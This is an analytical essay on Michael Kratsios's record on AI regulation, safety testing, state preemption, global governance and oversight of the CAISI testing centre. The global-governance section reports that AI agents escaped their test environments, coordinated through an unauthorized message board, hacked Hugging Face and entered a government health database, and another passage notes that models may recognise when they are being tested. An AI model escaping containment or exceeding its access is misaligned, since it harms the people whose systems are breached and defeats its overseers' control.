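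For 2027, the administration asked Congress to cut non-defence discretionary spending by 10% and to give the National Institutes of Health $41 billion, 13% less than in 2026, according to Duke University's *President Releases FY 27 Budget Request*. That would cut the institutes' funding by about $6 billion. The request for NSF is less than half of its 2026 funding, which implies a cut of more than $4 billion. Together, the two cuts would be about twice the Genesis commitment, though that commitment may cover a different period.

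Congress doesn't have to agree to any of this. If it did, funding for AI would grow while funding for other sciences shrank, much as the Computing Research Association warned in 2025. That would also make NSTM-5 harder to carry out, because the memo calls for ambitious new scientific datasets, and many of the researchers who could produce them depend on the budgets the administration wants to cut.

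## What has Kratsios said and done about AI safety and innovation?

Kratsios has been much clearer about which AI rules he opposes than about what would make an AI system safe. In his first major speech as director, in Austin, Texas, on 14 April 2025, he argued that decades of regulation had held American technology back and that the country could choose to move faster. Because the speech was about technology in general, it gives little idea of what he would do about a dangerous AI model.

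### The Senate hearing of September 2025

He went into more detail on 10 September 2025, when senators questioned him about the AI Action Plan. In his prepared statement, printed in the Senate Commerce Committee's transcript, he promised "responsible boldness" instead of fear, and "pro-growth protections" for workers, families and children, but didn't use the word "safety".

Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, asked whether a national AI law should include risk assessments, disclosure to users and privacy rules for training data. Kratsios answered that regulation should be "use case and sector specific, not broad and sweeping". He said the Food and Drug Administration needs very different rules for an AI diagnostic tool than the Department of Transportation needs for a self-driving car, and that both agencies already know how to update their rules for new technology. He said the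 European Union's attempt at a single AI law had left its innovators in "a pretty sad situation".

Kratsios mostly treated safety as a matter of preventing particular products from harming their users. He also praised the Take It Down Act, which makes platforms remove non-consensual sexual images, including AI-generated ones, and said he "directionally" agreed with Senator Amy Klobuchar about protecting people from other deepfakes. But when she asked about harm from chatbots, he talked about teaching schoolchildren what AI can and can't do, which may help some children but puts no duty on the companies.

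When old rules don't fit a new product, Kratsios prefers regulatory sandboxes, which let a company test the product under a temporary waiver while regulators watch. His example was a first-term drone pilot programme that produced the data behind a recently proposed rule on flying drones beyond the operator's sight. Senator Ted Cruz was about to introduce a bill for an AI sandbox programme within OSTP, with two-year waivers, and Kratsios welcomed the idea. But he told Senator Maria Cantwell that agencies should still decide on individual waivers.

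In his most useful answer on safety, Kratsios said his "number one priority" for the measurement agency NIST would be the science of evaluating models. He said people rush to argue about what to test before anyone knows well enough how to test. This is a real problem, since a model might pass a test because it is harmless, because the questions were badly chosen, or because it recognized that it was being tested, and you couldn't tell which from the score alone. He expected that once NIST had worked out sound methods, any agency or company that wanted to run a test could use them, but he didn't propose making tests mandatory.

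Kratsios said even less about the most serious risks. When asked about biosecurity, he said several agencies could already test language models for biological risks, then turned to what he called the more important opportunity, using AI for breakthroughs in biology.

He was much stricter about political bias. A July 2025 executive order directed agencies to buy only language models that are "truth seeking and accurate", and Kratsios told senators that companies' eagerness to sell to the government gave the government "a lot of leverage" over how they build their models. Democrats asked why agencies were then using Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI, which had produced antisemitic material. He agreed that such output wasn't truth-seeking but wouldn't say that Grok should lose its contracts, since the detailed guidance wasn't finished. He therefore accepts some government conditions on how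 models behave, and the government could use the same leverage to require safety tests.

### Federal rules and state laws

At the same hearing, Kratsios said his office was "on the hook" for a request for information on regulations that hinder AI. OSTP published the request on 26 September 2025, asking the public to identify federal rules that block AI outright, that assume a human is doing the work, or that are too unclear for a company to follow with confidence. Kratsios had promised Senator Marsha Blackburn that the committee would get a summary of the rules respondents identified.

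Kratsios's office, OSTP, asked which rules get in AI's way. This is one of the actions we can most safely credit to him, because his own office ran it. The question is sensible, since a rule written for a human driver or a paper form can easily block a useful product for no good reason. But OSTP asked only about those rules and not about the dangers that existing rules miss, and one would need to know both before concluding that existing regulators are enough.

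Kratsios also opposed letting each state write its own AI rules. He told Cruz that a "patchwork" of state laws would favour large companies over small ones, because large companies have "armies of lawyers". Cruz had attacked Colorado's law for policing unequal outcomes between groups, and Kratsios called it a good example of why federal law should override state laws.

The point about small companies is good, but it's weaker against laws aimed at the biggest developers. California's frontier AI law, signed later that month, puts its heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which can presumably afford the legal costs of complying.

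Senator Gary Peters pointed to a different weakness in the Action Plan, which would steer federal AI money away from states with "burdensome" rules while respecting "prudent" ones. He asked who would decide which rules were which, and Kratsios said the heads of the agencies would. Peters then asked him to promise that Michigan wouldn't lose money over its laws against AI-generated sexual exploitation and political deepfakes. Kratsios replied, correctly, that he had no control over agencies' budgets.

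President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025. It assigned Kratsios and David Sacks, then the president's AI adviser, to draft a proposal for Congress that would replace conflicting state laws with a national framework. The proposal was to leave some state laws alone, including those on child safety. The order also required the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the ones it considered most burdensome.

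The order couldn't cancel any state law by itself, so a lot depended on what the national framework contained. If Congress overrode the states and left everything to sector regulators, a danger that belonged to no particular sector could go unregulated.

### The House hearing of January 2026

When a House subcommittee examined the Action Plan on 14 January 2026, Kratsios repeated the call for regulatory clarity he had made in the Senate.

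The House Science Committee's briefing for the hearing describes the AI testing the administration had accepted by then. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute into CAISI, since renamed CAISSI. He told it to test American and foreign models for national security risks, such as helping with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, and to make voluntary agreements with companies. The Action Plan gave it more work, including helping the government prepare for AI incidents.

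The government remained interested in severe risks after dropping "safety" from CAISI's name. Kratsios had also said in the Senate that he would like to work with Senator Todd Young on a bill to put CAISI into law. But a company could decline to take part, and the tasks in the briefing don't include stopping the release of a model that does badly.

### Global governance

Kratsios has been firmest in opposing international control of AI. At a UN Security Council debate on 24 September 2025, speakers warned that misused AI could threaten humanity's existence, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. Kratsios said there that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control", as the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* reported.

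He took the same position in February 2026 while leading the American delegation to an AI summit in New Delhi. AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) quotes him as saying that bureaucracies and centralized control would keep AI from leading to a brighter future. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) also recalled that Vice President Vance had tried a year earlier to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity". Kratsios evidently approved of that aim.

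AI safety had become harder to dismiss by the time Kratsios returned to the Security Council on 23 September 2026. In July, AI agents built by OpenAI had escaped their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorized message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes both incidents and notes that the meeting was the council's first specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI.

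Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI asked the council for safeguards. Amodei wanted countries to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, and to set common standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control. Kratsios replied that worries about controlling AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to create new global governance, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, sided with the company leaders and said Britain would seek a single set of global standards when it leads the G20 in 2027.

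Kratsios didn't dismiss the worries, and he accepted international discussion as long as it didn't "drift toward global governance", according to an article from the Center on International Cooperation. The article also mentions a narrow agreement between the United States and China on AI incidents, so the administration was evidently willing to make some deals. Countries could also adopt common tests, as Amodei wanted, without giving an international body power over American companies. Kratsios may have more room to agree with Amodei than either speech suggests.

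Kratsios's latest long interview, with the economist Tyler Cowen in *The New York Times* in October 2026, seems to have been mostly about science. Donovan (2026), in *What’s Really Behind the Science Slowdown the White House Wants to Fix?*, highlights Kratsios's claims that science is slowing down, that the private sector should do more of it, and that scientists must adapt to AI to stay relevant. Donovan thinks the evidence for a slowdown is weak. If Donovan is right, one of Kratsios's reasons for hurrying AI into laboratories is weaker too, although AI could still be useful there.

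### How good is his case?

Kratsios argues that general AI rules slow down useful products, that existing regulators can deal with the dangers, and that China gains from any delay.

Relying on existing regulators works well for finished products. A medical regulator knows far more about diagnosis than a new AI agency would, and a badly designed general law could put a spell checker through the same process as a surgical robot.

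Regulating AI by sector works badly for the Hugging Face attack. The agents were still in testing, so there was no medical device or car for a sector regulator to inspect. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon raises the same difficulty, because the danger comes from a general ability rather than a product sold in one industry. Cruz pointed out at the Senate hearing that using AI doesn't make illegal conduct legal, and the threat of lawsuits probably makes companies more careful. But courts usually act after the harm is done, which is too late if the harm is an epidemic.

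Kratsios's own example of cars also supports his critics' case. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) explains that the federal road safety agency crashes cars into walls, publishes the results and sets national standards. Kratsios wants sector regulators like this one to handle AI, but no federal agency has similar powers over the most advanced models, where the administration relies on companies to cooperate voluntarily.

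Kratsios told the Senate that America had a comfortable lead over China in 2020 and that the gap had closed significantly by 2024. The United States had no general AI law in those years, so regulation can't easily explain much of the change. He also worried that other countries would build on Chinese chips and models if American ones weren't available first. This is a better argument for speed, since a government that has built its tax or health systems on one country's technology won't switch easily. Still, a short safety test for a handful of the most capable models would probably cause much less delay than a law covering every use of AI, and he didn't give the senators an estimate of either delay.

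Critics also face a problem, because a testing law needs good tests. If Kratsios is right that the science is immature, Congress could lock in tests that miss the real dangers. Calls for rules from the heads of leading AI companies warrant a little caution too, since smaller rivals may find those rules harder to meet. But neither point is a strong reason to leave testing optional. Congress could require developers to submit only the most powerful models for testing, and let experts update the methods. This would not affect most small companies.

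I think Kratsios argues convincingly against a single law for all AI, but his case against narrow, binding rules for the most dangerous models is fairly weak.

### The testing framework and the company accord

In 2026 the administration did more about advanced models than one would expect from Kratsios's speeches. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, and in August the White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced, or "frontier", models. It had not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) described the measures under discussion with companies as secret and reported that lawmakers had attacked the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc".

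The government has decent reasons to keep some of this private. A published list of test questions about biological weapons would help people who want to build them, and companies could train their models to pass. But the government could keep the questions secret and still publish which risks it tests for and what happens when a model fails. Without that information, outsiders can't judge whether the framework is strict or requires almost nothing.

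In September Trump also reached a voluntary safety accord with six AI companies, with deadlines in December. ABC News reported that he asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", but that his administration hasn't explained how it will check that they do it.

As the president's science adviser, Kratsios probably played some part in this, and he may have worked on all of it. But these reports credit the White House or the president, and Susie Wiles, not Kratsios, coordinated AI policy for much of the year. It would be a mistake to treat the framework or the accord as his policy.

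### Who oversees CAISSI?

On 12 October 2026 The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. This is the clearest sign of a larger role for Kratsios in safety testing. The Information also reported that, six months earlier, Lutnick had invited the two men to co-manage the centre. These details come from Reuters' summary of the story, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Reuters couldn't immediately reach the White House or the Commerce Department for comment.

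Both claims come from anonymous officials. A White House official described the planned move, saying that trouble coordinating with Commerce had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to where the White House makes AI decisions. A senior Commerce Department official described the invitation. That account makes Lutnick look cooperative, so it warrants some caution. The Reuters summary also doesn't specify how Kratsios responded to the invitation or whether he managed anything at the centre in those six months.

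An Associated Press story of 8 November, carried by ABC News, partly supports this account. Two former officials told the AP that CAISSI's staff reported informally to a White House office. They too spoke anonymously, to protect current staff, and the story doesn't name the office.

The centre was struggling by then. One director lost the job in April within days of being hired. The next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST has been filling in. CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, although the administration has requested more for 2027. The centre has stopped publishing its safety reports, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

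Critics fear that officials close to the president could change or suppress findings that embarrass the AI industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the AP that she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would make such policy. Others think that being closer to Trump could bring the centre more attention and money. If both happen, the centre could be well funded and keep the president informed but fail to warn the public.

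The White House didn't answer the AP's specific questions about CAISSI. It replied that Trump had set up a "Super Intelligence Force", had commissioned a report on AI risks and would ensure continued American leadership. It didn't say whether the centre can publish a finding that the White House dislikes.

The testing centre's silence is especially awkward for Kratsios. He told the Senate in 2025 that it was "more important than ever" for America to lead on model evaluation, because China wanted to write the world's AI rules through a new body in Shanghai. Other countries are unlikely to follow an American testing centre that has no permanent director and publishes nothing. The Commerce Department is responsible for much of that, but Kratsios will share the responsibility if he now helps run the centre.

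### The October task force

Jay Clayton, the intelligence director who took over the AI portfolio in October, leads a new task force with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. It appears to be the body that the White House calls the Super Intelligence Force. Kratsios isn't one of its leaders, so on general AI policy he now has to work with a coordinator who has the president's explicit mandate.

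Kratsios remains head of OSTP, and he may gain influence over CAISI if the reported move goes ahead. Trump has also asked the president's council of outside science advisers, which Kratsios co-chairs, for the report on AI risks. Kratsios will presumably help shape the report, and it would be a natural place for him to explain which severe risks he takes seriously and whether voluntary testing is enough to deal with them.
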